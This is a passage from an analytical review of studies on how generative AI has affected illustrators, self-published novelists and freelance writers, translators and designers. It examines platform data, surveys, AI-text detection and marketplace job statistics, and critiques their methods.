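The claim that artists with money at stake cut back more is weaker than the two percentages suggest. The triple difference is −0.154 − (−0.099) = −0.055, but the first column shows that commercial illustrators' own posting held up better than that of other illustrators. The gap between illustrators and comic artists is wider among commercial artists only because commercial comic artists posted about 12% more than other comic artists. If those comic artists were promoting new books and illustrators had no similar reason to post, AI did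 not cause the extra loss. The −0.055 is also only weakly distinguishable from zero, though the corresponding figure for pictures made without AI (−0.072) is more clearly so.

A second triple difference compares franchises, such as Pokémon or the video game Genshin Impact, since most pictures on Pixiv are fan art. For each major franchise, Kim and colleagues divided the number of AI illustrations that newcomers posted per month after the launch by the number of all illustrations posted per month before it. They then tested whether illustrators' posts fell more, relative to comic artists' posts, in franchises where this ratio was higher. A franchise that was going out of fashion would lose both illustrations and comics, so the comparison largely rules out declining popularity as an explanation.

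Compared with a franchise with no AI pictures, one where they equalled half the earlier output had an estimated further fall of about 45% in bookmarks per illustration. For uploads, the estimated further fall was only about 7%, and a slope that steep would occur by chance about 7.5% of the time if AI pictures and uploads were unrelated. This is good evidence that AI pictures drew attention away from human ones in the same franchise, but only suggestive evidence that artists posted less as a result.

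Some artists changed what they drew. Before the launch, about 20% of the tags used by the most exposed 15% of illustrators were ones that later became popular in AI posts. That share then fell by two to three percentage points. These illustrators also spread their work over slightly more franchises, perhaps to reduce the risk that AI images would flood all of them.

At the same time, pixiv (2022) announced in a notice to users that it would introduce AI labels, a search filter and separate rankings for AI work from late October, and that it had no plans to ban such work completely. In November, it announced changes to its paid request service to prevent misunderstandings between fans and artists who use AI. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the generator's launch and the site's response. The filter should have protected human artists' audience, but the lack of a full ban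 might have discouraged some artists from posting.

Artists seem to react to a site's position on AI as well as to competition. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* examines two Chinese art sites in early 2023. Artists posted less on Lofter after it launched an image generator, even though it withdrew the tool within days, and more on Graffiti Kingdom after that site banned AI pictures. Artists who objected to Lofter's generator cited copyright infringement and poor quality as well as the risk of replacement. Part of the fall on Pixiv could also be due to protest or fear of future competition.

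### Why orders could rise while posting fell

Pixiv is free to browse, so a cheaper way of making pictures cannot attract viewers by lowering the price, and mostly adds pictures that compete for the same attention. Mihuashi customers pay for a drawing of a particular character, so a lower price can bring in someone who would otherwise have bought nothing.

Newcomers also find it much easier to get started on Pixiv, where anyone can upload a hundred pictures, than on Mihuashi, where a customer has to choose them over artists with a record of finished work. That may be why newcomers posted most of the AI pictures on Pixiv while established artists kept almost all the orders on Mihuashi.

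Some artists may even have posted less because they had more paid work. Neither study follows the same person across sites, so neither can test this, and it would not explain why each picture received fewer bookmarks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they don't observe creators' full earnings. Artists use free posts to find subscribers and customers, so a 30% loss of bookmarks could eventually cost them a lot of money, but nobody has measured how much. Design jobs on general freelance platforms, which a later section covers, are closer to ordinary commercial work than the work on either site.

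### What illustrators say about their income

Surveys can cover individual artists' work and income, which the platform studies could not follow. In January 2024, 26% of illustrators surveyed by the Society of Authors, a British trade body, said they had lost work to generative AI (European Writers' Council, *SoA Survey UK*, 2024), and 37% said their income had fallen because of it (Literary Hub, *More than a third of translators think they've already lost work*). Some may have kept their clients at lower fees, which would explain why more reported lower income than lost work. The survey had 787 respondents across all professions (The Bookseller, *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*). The society invited its 12,500 members and other authors, so at most about 6% of those invited replied. Image generators have improved so much since then that the result is mainly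 of historical interest.

The results of newer surveys differ widely. *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"* (Amber V) and *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* (The Decoder) cover a large survey by the Freelance League of Japan. *AI Impact* (Asia Business Daily) covers a smaller one by the newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of artists mainly in North America and Europe. The Independent describes a British report based on evidence from creators in several professions.

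| Survey or report | Respondents | Reported effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance League of Japan, 2025 | 24,991 creators, 54% of them illustrators | 12% earned less |
| Nikkei, March–April 2026 | About 300 visual creators | 22% earned less, 9% more, 49% the same |
| Jiang and colleagues, October 2025 to January 2026 | 378 professional visual artists | 54% say it reduced their income |
| British creators' organisations, January 2026 | Over 10,000 creators, all professions | Nearly a third of illustrators lost commissions or had projects cancelled |

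Recruitment probably explains much of the range from 12% to 54%. Jiang and colleagues asked most participants for evidence, such as a portfolio, that they were professional artists. This keeps out impostors but doesn't affect which artists choose to take part. The first author, who is also an illustrator, recruited people at a convention and through social networks, and participants were told that the survey was about AI's effects on their work. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that artists with strong negative views may be over-represented and don't claim the results apply to all artists.

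The British report comes from organisations that want the government to act. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* names the Association of Illustrators among them. *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the association's invitation to a later survey, says that the association will use the data in campaigning and that "The more illustrators respond, the stronger the evidence becomes." It also asks people whom AI has not affected to reply, but they have less reason to. If 10% of illustrators had lost income and were three times as likely as the others to answer, the survey would report 25%. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias, so the 24,991 replies in Japan do little to guard against it.

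Respondents also have to work out why they lost work, since clients who stop calling seldom explain. When the Australian Society of Authors asked whether respondents had lost job opportunities to generative AI, 6% said yes, 47% said no and 47% were unsure. An illustrator might mistakenly blame AI when a client has cut its budget, or never learn that a regular client now generates its own pictures. General anxiety may also affect the answers. In the large Japanese survey, 88.6% considered AI a serious threat to their livelihood, about seven times as many as said it had already reduced their earnings.

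Evidence that doesn't depend on artists identifying the cause provides one check on the surveys. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) describes an annual survey of 1,500 illustrators about their working lives in general, which found that income growth was declining. Harm from AI could explain this, but so could many other things. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, concludes that the results fit an early shift in artists' tasks better than immediate harm to their employment, but that later effects are possible. Labour statistics can easily miss side income from commissions, so they don't rule out losses like those the surveys report.

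Artists can report more reliably on what clients ask of them. About a third of Jiang and colleagues' respondents said that clients or employers now expected work sooner. Asia Business Daily reports that clients had asked 24% of creators to prove that they had not used AI. In Jiang and colleagues' study, one artist reported now recording themselves making most of their work in case someone accuses them of using AI. This is unpaid work that a count of orders or uploads would not include.

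## Self-published novels and the crowding of the market

Daily sales records for self-published novels on Amazon show what human-written and generated books earn more directly than uploads or surveys do. Chakrabarty and colleagues, three of whom also ran the fifty-author experiment, began with self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. They dropped titles that had never ranked in Amazon's top 1.5 million, which removed books with almost no sales. They then drew a random sample from the rest, roughly in proportion to each genre's new releases. One of the five largest publishers supplied sales records up to June 2026, which were usable for 14,419 novels.

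Version 3.3 of Pangram divided every chapter into short windows and labelled each one. A novel has "no AI text" only if Pangram labelled every window human-written. It has "light" AI text if Pangram flagged up to 25% of the windows, and "substantial" if it flagged more. The table covers each book's pre-orders and roughly its first 90 days on sale.

| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
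|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On these figures, the average novel with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as the average novel with none. But the 12.1% is an average over a period in which such books went from rare to common. Their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. This share is of recent self-published novels in the sample, not of all novels sold on Amazon.

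### How weak sellers dilute a market

Suppose that 1,000 human-written novels share $1 million of sales a quarter, or $1,000 each. Then 1,000 generated novels go on sale, each attracting only a tenth as many buyers as a human one. If readers spend the same amount in total, each human novel now earns

$1,000,000 / (1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000) ≈ $909

With 10,000 generated novels, it would earn $500, even though each generated novel earned only $50. This can happen even if nobody prefers the generated books and nearly all of them sell poorly.

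The loss depends on total spending staying the same. If the wider choice led readers to spend 10% more, human authors would lose no income from the first 1,000 generated novels. Showing dilution therefore requires an estimate of what human-written novels would have earned without the generated ones, which was missing in *Kadrey*.

### A catalogue that starts from nothing

In their most prominent figures, Chakrabarty and colleagues compare the first quarter of 2023 with the first quarter of 2026. The number of books released grew 38.3-fold and the number selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. They conclude that the supply of books is growing faster than spending on them.

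These multiples are weak evidence because the sample contains no books from before 2023. Even at a constant release rate, the cumulative catalogue would have grown 13-fold in 13 quarters. It grew 38.3-fold, so releases averaged about 2.9 times the first quarter's rate, a much smaller increase than most people would infer from "38-fold".

The figures also imply a 54% fall in revenue per selling book, which could happen without any change in the market. Suppose that 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter, the average is $1,000 per novel. In the thirteenth, 1,300 novels earn $220,000 in total, an average of $169. Revenue per selling book has fallen by 83%, even though each novel earns as much as earlier novels did at the same age.

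The small starting sample also affects the results on top-ranking books. Chakrabarty and colleagues built their own "Top 25" for each genre from the sampled books alone. The sample has only about 380 books from the first quarter of 2023, and science fiction makes up about 3% of the full sample, so that quarter probably had about a dozen science fiction books. All of them would have been in the genre's Top 25, and many were bound to lose their places as more books entered the sample.

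By mid-2026, books with light or substantial AI text held about 40% of the Top 25 places. This is good evidence that some of them sell well. It doesn't show how much money other authors lost, because each book that enters a list of 25 displaces another, even when total sales are growing.

### Earnings from books of the same age

A better comparison uses only each book's launch window, meaning its pre-orders and the period up to 90 days after release. In seven of the eight genres, novels with no detected AI text earned less per title in this window if they were released in 2025 rather than 2023. Older books and poorly selling books that Pangram identified as containing AI text can't lower this average, so the drop is fairly strong evidence that new novels without detected AI text were earning less per title.

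The evidence that AI caused the fall is much weaker. Generated books entered every genre, so no genre can serve as a comparison for what would have happened without them. The timing also fits poorly with a simple account of dilution, because revenue per title rose in 2024 for all three groups of books, when AI text was already spreading, and fell only afterwards.

Seven of the eight genres fell. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, seven or more would fall only 3.5% of the time. But the genres share many readers and the same shop, so a general drop in demand or a rise in advertising costs would probably push most of them down together. A few hits can also move a genre's average a long way; one novel with substantial AI text earned $643,000 in its first year.

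Chakrabarty and colleagues argue against a market-wide trend mainly by pointing to one exception, the genre that combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI text appeared there later and in smaller amounts than in any other genre, and revenue per novel rose by 35% among novels with no AI text. Dilution would predict this, but the evidence comes from only one genre, and readers may simply have become keener on fantasy. Several genres with little AI text would make a stronger comparison. A genre that excluded generated books for reasons unrelated to demand, as the stock image marketplace did with branded pictures, would be better still.

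The mix of authors in the "no AI text" group may also have changed. One flagged window is enough to remove a novel from the group. If successful authors began using chatbots to rewrite a few paragraphs, their books would leave the group and its average would fall even if no one lost sales. The average would rise if less successful authors were more likely to do so, which would hide part of any loss in sales.

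Subscription borrowing is one way generated books might reduce other authors' sales. Members of Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, borrow books for a flat monthly fee, so trying an unknown author costs them nothing extra. Novels with no AI text had a higher sales share than those with substantial AI text, but the gap was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more Kindle Unlimited titles. However, the comparison covers only eight genres, which may differ in many other ways. The sales data also don't separate borrowing from buying. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculate revenue as copies multiplied by price, which may be a poor guide to authors' income in genres where people mostly borrow.

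### Readers' gains and authors' losses

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied new English-language ebooks on Amazon, including non-fiction. They had no sales records, so they measured use by the number of reader ratings, adjusted for how long each book had been available. They also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through Pangram. The fourth column below is calculated from the second and third.

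| Year | New ebooks | Share with detected AI text | Ebooks without it | Estimated gain to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | near zero | about 1.29 million | none |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million | 7.2% |

Books with AI text account for nearly all of the surge, while the number of books without it has stayed fairly steady. The surge was smaller in fiction than in some kinds of non-fiction. New romance titles roughly tripled from the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, while new travel titles rose ninefold.

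Books with AI text got 61% fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month. Most of the difference comes from which authors use AI. In a separate sample from eight small categories, the gap for 2025 releases was 78% overall but 29% between books by the same author. Authors who were less successful before 2023 were more likely to use AI, which suggests that changes in which authors are in the "no AI text" group may have hidden part of the fall in novelists' revenue.

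To estimate the gain to readers, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated consumer surplus, the value that readers get from books beyond what they pay. In their model, it is proportional to

ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ_j/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

where δ_j is the appeal of book j, which they infer from its use, and the sum runs over all the books on offer. The parameter σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how readily readers swap one book for another. They calculated the surplus with and without the books containing AI text, and the difference is the gain. Reimers and Waldfogel's January draft had put the long-run gain at a quarter to a half, but their May revision replaced this with the much smaller estimates in the table.

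The same model implies a loss for human authors, which Reimers and Waldfogel don't report. Let h be the share of all use that goes to books without AI text. These books get about h^σ times the use they would get if books with AI text did not exist, because new ebooks are a small part of the market as Reimers and Waldfogel define it. Their main estimate uses a σ of 0.443, from an earlier study of theirs. A 7.2% gain to readers implies that h is about 0.88, so books with AI text get about 12% of use.

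| σ | Gain to readers in 2025 | Implied loss of use for books without AI text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 3% |
| 0.443 | 7.2% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 9% |

In the model, the more interchangeable books are, the less readers gain from extra ones and the more human authors lose. These losses are derived from the model's assumptions rather than observed, but they show why a 12% share for books with AI text doesn't necessarily mean a 12% loss for everyone else.

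Reimers and Waldfogel also found that the average use of human-written books stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025, which seems to conflict with the fall in novelists' revenue per title. The results may differ partly because the study's average covers 30 categories, most of them non-fiction. The study also averages the logarithm of ratings, which reflects typical books, whereas average revenue depends heavily on bestsellers. Price cuts could also lower revenue without reducing the number of readers.

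Authors who were active before 2023 have released more books since 2024, unlike the established illustrators on Pixiv, who posted less. Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced these authors. That seems right for the number of books they publish, but that number doesn't show what they earn. If earnings per book fell by 25%, an author who went from two books a year to three would earn 12.5% more in total, for more work, while one who still wrote two would earn 25% less.

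### Prolific pen names

Lower production costs can dilute a market only if people publish more as a result. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 author names after the first novel with substantial AI text appeared under each. Books then came out faster under 311 of the names, including 287 of the 385 that had more such novels. The share is higher in the smaller group partly because it excludes names that stopped using AI. A name with no earlier book in the data also counts as faster if any book comes out under it later.

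Pen names make these figures harder to interpret. A romance writer known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. The study could count her as 21 authors, and it would count established authors as newcomers if they published generated books under a new name. It therefore probably understates how much of the output comes from a few people, although pen names do not affect its sales or revenue totals.

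Publishing very quickly is not new. Hart told The Guardian that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who can produce at least one book a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). She also said she knows authors who employ more than a dozen ghostwriters. If she is right about the algorithm, AI lets many more people gain this advantage without a staff. Slower novelists could then lose visibility even if readers liked their books just as much.

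### When the detector is wrong

Both studies rely on Pangram to identify AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite very low error rates, with Pangram flagging 0.04% of human texts and missing 0.14% of generated ones. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports the developer's own tests by type of text. In these, Pangram flagged 0.01% of long human-written fiction and other creative writing in English, and missed 0.23% of generated creative writing.

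Independent tests also suggest that Pangram is accurate on ordinary text. Epoch AI, a research group, found that it flagged none of 495 human passages and missed only one of 99 fiction passages in which a model imitated a particular author. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) describes an earlier audit that found error rates near zero on medium-length and long passages. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, Pangram detected almost no AI text in books released before 2023, as expected.

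Even a tiny error rate can matter when one flagged window reclassifies a whole novel. If a novel has 200 windows and each has an independent 0.04% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%, or about 2% if the rate per window is 0.01%. Some books in the "light" group are therefore probably entirely human-written. False alarms would rarely put a human-written novel in the "substantial" group, since Pangram would have to misclassify more than 50 windows, but this could happen if it consistently mistook one author's style for AI writing.

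AI text that the detector misses could cause a more serious bias by making human earnings appear to fall. Suppose that human-written novels earn $1,000 each in both 2023 and 2025, AI-generated novels earn $500, and the AI-generated share of novels rises from 10% to 40%. If the detector misses a fifth of the AI-generated novels, average earnings in the "no AI text" group fall from about $989 to $941, or by 5%, even though human-written novels earn as much as before. With a miss rate of 0.14%, the fall is negligible. If the missed books sell unusually well, they instead hide human losses and cause AI's share of sales to be underestimated.

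The 0.14% may not apply to text that someone has tried to disguise. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite academic abstracts or write new ones, then ran the results through a "humanizer", a program that makes generated text harder to detect. Pangram 3.2 missed more than 96% of them. Short abstracts differ greatly from novels, and version 3.3 was supposed to be better at catching disguised text, so this miss rate can't be applied to the Amazon sample. But Pangram flagged only 3% of the excerpts from fine-tuned models in the fifty-author experiment, so disguise is a real possibility in fiction too.

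According to The Decoder, Pangram's developer has since released version 4 and says it catches 98.83% of disguised text. Running it on the same novels would be a useful check. Another check could use plot and structure, which are harder to disguise than wording. *StoryScope* (2026) had a model remove clichés and overwritten prose from 278 generated stories. A classifier based on narrative features scored 95.5% before the edits and 93.9% after them.

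Pangram can also flag human writing that a model has edited. In Karr and colleagues' study, it flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts after a model had rewritten them to improve the prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) notes that Pangram labels text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain threshold, so light corrections may go undetected. A novel with "substantial AI text" could therefore be one that a person wrote and a chatbot polished. If it outsells another novel, the competition might be between two human authors, one of whom used a chatbot for editing.

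### Rare phrases shared with earlier books

Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how much the best-selling novels overlap with existing books. They looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. A novel's score is the percentage of its words that fall inside these phrases.

| Group | Average score |
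|---|---|
| 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text | 45.0% |
| 50 top-earning novels with no AI text | 37.7% |
| 200 top-earning novels with substantial AI text | 41.6% |
| 200 top-earning novels with no AI text | 37.2% |
| 200 novels that won or were nominated for literary awards | 19.1% |

Among the 200 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, each tenfold increase in revenue was associated with an overlap score 7.6 percentage points higher. For novels with no AI text, the increase was 1.1 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two slopes could be due to chance (p = 0.063), so the evidence that overlap is more closely tied to revenue for bestsellers with AI text is only suggestive. The result also does not show that the shared phrases helped sell the books.

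High overlap doesn't show copying. One of the phrases found in the AI books is "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water", which two romance writers could easily invent independently by combining familiar images. Human-written bestsellers score 37%, so a lot of overlap seems normal in genre fiction. The score also adds up matches from any number of books, so a novel could score 45% by sharing a few words with each of thousands of volumes, without taking a paragraph from any of them. Some of those volumes might also be AI-generated, in which case the overlap could reflect two models' tendency to produce similar phrases.

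Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot establish copying from a specific title. It also isn't a test for AI authorship, although the AI and copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) described it as an additional check on whether a book was generated. Evidence of copying would require long passages that match an identifiable earlier book, and some reason to think that the model or its user had access to it.

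## Freelance writing, translation and design jobs after ChatGPT

Most freelance copywriters, translators and designers start work only after a client orders it, so studies of freelance marketplaces measure labour substitution. These studies resemble the study of anime commissions on Mihuashi but cover more ordinary commercial work.

Economists studied these marketplaces early because clients there can react to a new tool within weeks. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* notes that a company can let a freelancer's contract expire without severance pay or a formal dismissal. Freelancers also tend to sell well-defined tasks, such as a blog post or a logo, that require little knowledge of the client's business. The marketplaces also keep good records. Upwork, one of the largest, shows each freelancer's past jobs, and researchers have downloaded every job posted on a similar site over two years.

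### Fewer posts for writing jobs

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied 1.2 million fixed-price job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large global marketplace that they do not name. They sorted the posts into types by the skills that clients asked for. Their comparison group was "manual-intensive" work, meaning data entry, audio services and video services, which scores lower than writing or software on an index of exposure to language models. (Exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks a model could do or speed up.)

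In the eight months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, posts for writing jobs fell by 30% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for software, app and web development fell by 21%, and posts for engineering by 10%. A separate analysis found that posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17% relative to the same comparison group in the year after July 2022, when the first of the main image generators opened to the public.

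The paper's averages make it possible to rebuild the writing estimate. They are logarithms of the number of posts per week in each country.

| Type of job | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| Data entry | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Video services | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 |
| Audio services | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 |

Writing posts fell by about 39% (−0.49 in logs), while the three comparison types fell by 12% on average (−0.13), so writing posts fell by 30% relative to the comparison types (−0.36). The relative fall would be 22% if writing were compared with data entry alone, and 34% if it were compared with audio and video. Clients may have started using ChatGPT for some data entry as well, which would make 22% too low, while the growing popularity of online video would make 34% too high.

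Three other statistical methods give estimates of 21% to 32% for the fall in writing posts. But the writing estimate compares only four types of job, so its published margin of error is unreliable, as was the one for the two categories on Mihuashi.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, avoided that problem by dividing jobs much more finely. They used software to group 1.6 million posts from September 2021 to August 2023 into 1,082 small markets of jobs needing similar skills. They then took the 917 markets whose skills were closest to what language models can do and compared them with the rest. The paper reports its coefficients as if they were percentages, so the table converts them to actual percentages.

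| Outcome in more exposed markets | As reported | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| Job posts | −22.1% | −20% |
| Freelancers' bids | −16.8% | −15% |
| Value of completed contracts | −31.5% | −27% |
| Average bids per job | +13.8% | +15% |

Demand fell more than supply, so more freelancers competed for each remaining job. The falls in posts and bids on their own imply that bids per job rose by only about 5%, so the direction of this result is more certain than its size. Demirci and colleagues also found that, among clients who posted jobs both before and after ChatGPT, bids per post rose by about 9% in writing, software and engineering relative to manual-intensive work.

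The two studies are probably not independent, because they seem to use data from the same marketplace. Neither names it, but they cover nearly the same months, and one lists 2,712 skill tags while the other lists 2,719. Liu and colleagues detected no effect of image generators on image-related jobs, whereas Demirci and colleagues found a 17% drop. If the site is the same, that drop would depend on how researchers choose and group the jobs they compare. The evidence that job posts for designers fell on this site is therefore weaker than the evidence that posts for writers did.

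### What happened to individual freelancers

Job posts show what clients wanted but not which freelancers lost work. For *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) collected the job histories of about 79,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations. According to the paper, writers' monthly new contracts fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% after ChatGPT's release. A similar analysis found that designers' contracts fell by 2.1% and their earnings by 5.2% after the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

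Those percentages are misleading, because most freelancers on Upwork start no new job in most months. Zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used a similar function that can handle it:

asinh(y) = ln(y + √(y² + 1))

A change in this function is close to a percentage change when y is well above zero, but not when most values are zero. The paper's other results give a better idea of the loss. A writer's chance of getting any new job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues put at about a tenth of the usual chance, and writers who got work got about 4.7% fewer jobs. Since 0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86, the number of jobs per writer fell by roughly 14%.

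The earnings figure depends on the currency unit. Measuring income in cents instead of dollars would add about 4.6 to the function's value in every month with income and nothing in months without any. Because the share of months with new work fell by 0.012, the coefficient would go from −0.052 to about −0.107, and the same data would seem to show an 11% loss instead of 5%. Earnings probably fell, but neither number measures the size of the drop. Without the control variables, the dollar-based coefficient shrinks to −0.035 and is no longer distinguishable from zero, whereas the fall in contracts remains.

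### Did the best freelancers lose most?

Hui and colleagues found no sign that experience or good reviews protected writers, and some signs that successful freelancers lost more. Jobs and past earnings are both on a logarithmic scale, so the coefficient of −0.005 means that doubling past earnings went with a further reduction in jobs of about a third of one per cent. The paper overstates this gradient by a factor of 100 when it says that each 1% of extra past earnings went with a further 0.5% reduction in jobs and a further 1.7% reduction in income. At that rate, a freelancer who had earned twice as much as a colleague would lose roughly an extra third of their jobs.

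Even the corrected gradient may not mean that top freelancers suffered a larger proportional loss. If one writer gets work in half of all months and another in a twentieth, and each loses a tenth of their work, the busy writer's chance of work in a given month falls by five percentage points and the other's by half a point. When most of the monthly observations are zeros, the busy writer's loss therefore looks ten times as large. Freelancers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge had a coefficient of about −0.041 for jobs, compared with −0.017 for those without. If badge holders worked two and a half times as often, their proportional losses would be about the same. The evidence does suggest that high-quality work didn't protect freelancers, but it doesn't establish that the best writers lost the largest share of their work.

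Liu and colleagues found that top-rated freelancers increased the programming content of the jobs they bid for by about seven percentage points, compared with just over one point for everyone else. Freelancers who moved towards programming avoided a fall in total earnings, while those who kept relying on exposed kinds of work earned about a fifth less. This does not show that moving would have helped the others, because people who can win programming contracts may have had better prospects to begin with.

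### Losses for translators and gains for web developers

*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) found that ChatGPT's release had opposite effects on freelance translators and web developers. The study followed freelancers from May 2022 to October 2023, leaving out November and December 2022 to avoid the holidays and any reaction before the release. The comparison group was freelancers who design buildings and other construction projects, matched to the translators and web developers by experience, pay and ratings.

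Translators took 9.0% fewer jobs in their own field and earned 29.7% less from them. Web developers took 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. These percentages have the same weakness as those for Upwork writers, because translators took a translation job in only about 19% of months before matching. The directions of the changes are more believable than their sizes, particularly the 66.5%.

Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with a model of competition between freelancers. In the textbook version of such a model, n identical freelancers each sell

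(a − c)/(n + 1)

where a is the strength of demand and c is the cost of producing one unit of work. AI lowers c, because freelancers finish faster, but it also lowers a, because some clients stop hiring. Freelancers gain as long as c falls by more than a. Once AI can do most of a job without them, further improvements reduce a faster than c, and they lose.

The model predicts that an occupation can move from gains to losses but not back. Qiao and colleagues looked at 13 occupations after the release of the original ChatGPT and again after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Some lost both times, some gained both times, and some gained and then lost, but none lost and then gained. This fits the model, although two releases a few months apart are limited evidence for a permanent rule.

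The gain for web developers seems to conflict with the 21% fall in posts for software, app and web development. Both results could be right if clients posted fewer small jobs while established developers won more of the rest. The comparison group might also explain the gain. If demand for building designs weakened in 2023, perhaps because higher interest rates discouraged construction, web developers would appear to gain even if their work had stayed the same. Weaker demand for building designs would also hide some of the translators' losses, so the finding that translators lost work is more reliable than the finding that web developers gained it.

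### How 2% and 30% can both be right

The best-known results differ less than they appear to, because the 2% fall in contracts on Upwork is really closer to 14%. The remaining gap has several likely causes, and the most important is that the studies count different things. Demirci and colleagues counted job posts, only about a quarter of which led to a hire on the site they studied. Hui and colleagues counted contracts, and only for freelancers whose accounts still existed in April 2023.

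In the invented example below, clients post 30% fewer writing jobs. Many of the missing posts would have come from people who were only considering hiring someone and now try ChatGPT first. The share of posts that lead to a contract therefore rises from 25% to 30%. Of the 1,000 writers, 140 find no work and close their accounts.

| Invented monthly numbers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
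| Posts | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Contracts | 250 | 210 | −16% |
| Contracts of the 860 writers who stay | 215 | 210 | −2% |
| Contracts of the 140 writers who leave | 35 | 0 | −100% |

A study of job posts would report a 30% fall, while a study of accounts that were still active would report a 2% fall. Both would be correct, because the writers who left would bear most of the loss and the second study would not count them.

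Liu and colleagues' data show a similar pattern within one marketplace. The total value of contracts in the more exposed markets fell by 27%. But among freelancers who had earned money before ChatGPT and kept bidding, those who worked only in the more exposed markets lost about 11% relative to those who worked only in less exposed markets. Newcomers and people who stopped bidding presumably account for much of the gap between the two figures.

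Hui and colleagues' data cover only the first five months after ChatGPT's release, and the losses were still growing. Demirci and colleagues' data cover eight months. The Upwork comparison group also includes occupations that ChatGPT probably affected to some extent. If those occupations lost work, the estimate of writers' relative loss would be too low. If some of them gained work, as web developers did in Qiao and colleagues' study, the estimate would be too high.

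### Other reasons for the decline

Companies relied heavily on remote work during the pandemic, and demand for freelancers might have been falling back towards normal anyway. Even data entry job posts fell after November 2022. A decline that affected all types of job equally would cancel out in a comparison between them, but the estimate would be biased if writing had boomed more than data entry and then had further to fall.

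To check for such differences, Demirci and colleagues ran a placebo test that treated November 2021 as ChatGPT's release date. It showed a fall of about 7% in writing, software and engineering posts, which was not distinguishable from zero but is a third of the estimate for the actual release. They also compared the trends before the actual release and could not reject the hypothesis that they were parallel (p = 0.18). This is weaker evidence because they had already excluded social media marketing, search engine optimisation and statistical analysis for having different trends. Adding most of the job types they had left out to the comparison group gave a similar overall fall, of 22%.

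Liu and colleagues detected no effect when they used a placebo date, also in November 2021. They then assigned markets to the "exposed" group at random many times, and the actual estimates were much larger than nearly all of the random ones. Qiao and colleagues found no significant differences in trends before the release, but they had only six months of earlier data.

Hui and colleagues compared each writer's months after ChatGPT with the same calendar months a year earlier, and often found larger losses than in their main analysis. This comparison accounts for seasonal patterns such as quiet holidays, but it can't rule out a post-pandemic slump, which would also make the later year worse. Their main analysis, which compares occupations, guards against that problem better.

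Changes to a marketplace's fees could also have affected freelancers. A fee that rose equally for everyone would mostly cancel out, but a minimum charge per contract would hurt translators more than other freelancers. In Qiao and colleagues' data, the average translation job paid $320, compared with $705 for construction design and $2,226 for web development. Charging freelancers more to bid would directly reduce bids but give clients little reason to post fewer jobs. Fees are therefore a more plausible rival explanation for changes in bids and earnings than for the fall in job posts.

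Clients and freelancers who know each other may move their business off the site. Hui and colleagues can't observe this, but they cite earlier research suggesting that freelancers rarely use several marketplaces and that online hiring is a poor substitute for hiring offline. Such moves could explain the results only if, from about the time of ChatGPT's release, writers left with their clients more often than other freelancers did. They seem unlikely to account for a 30% fall in posts within eight months.

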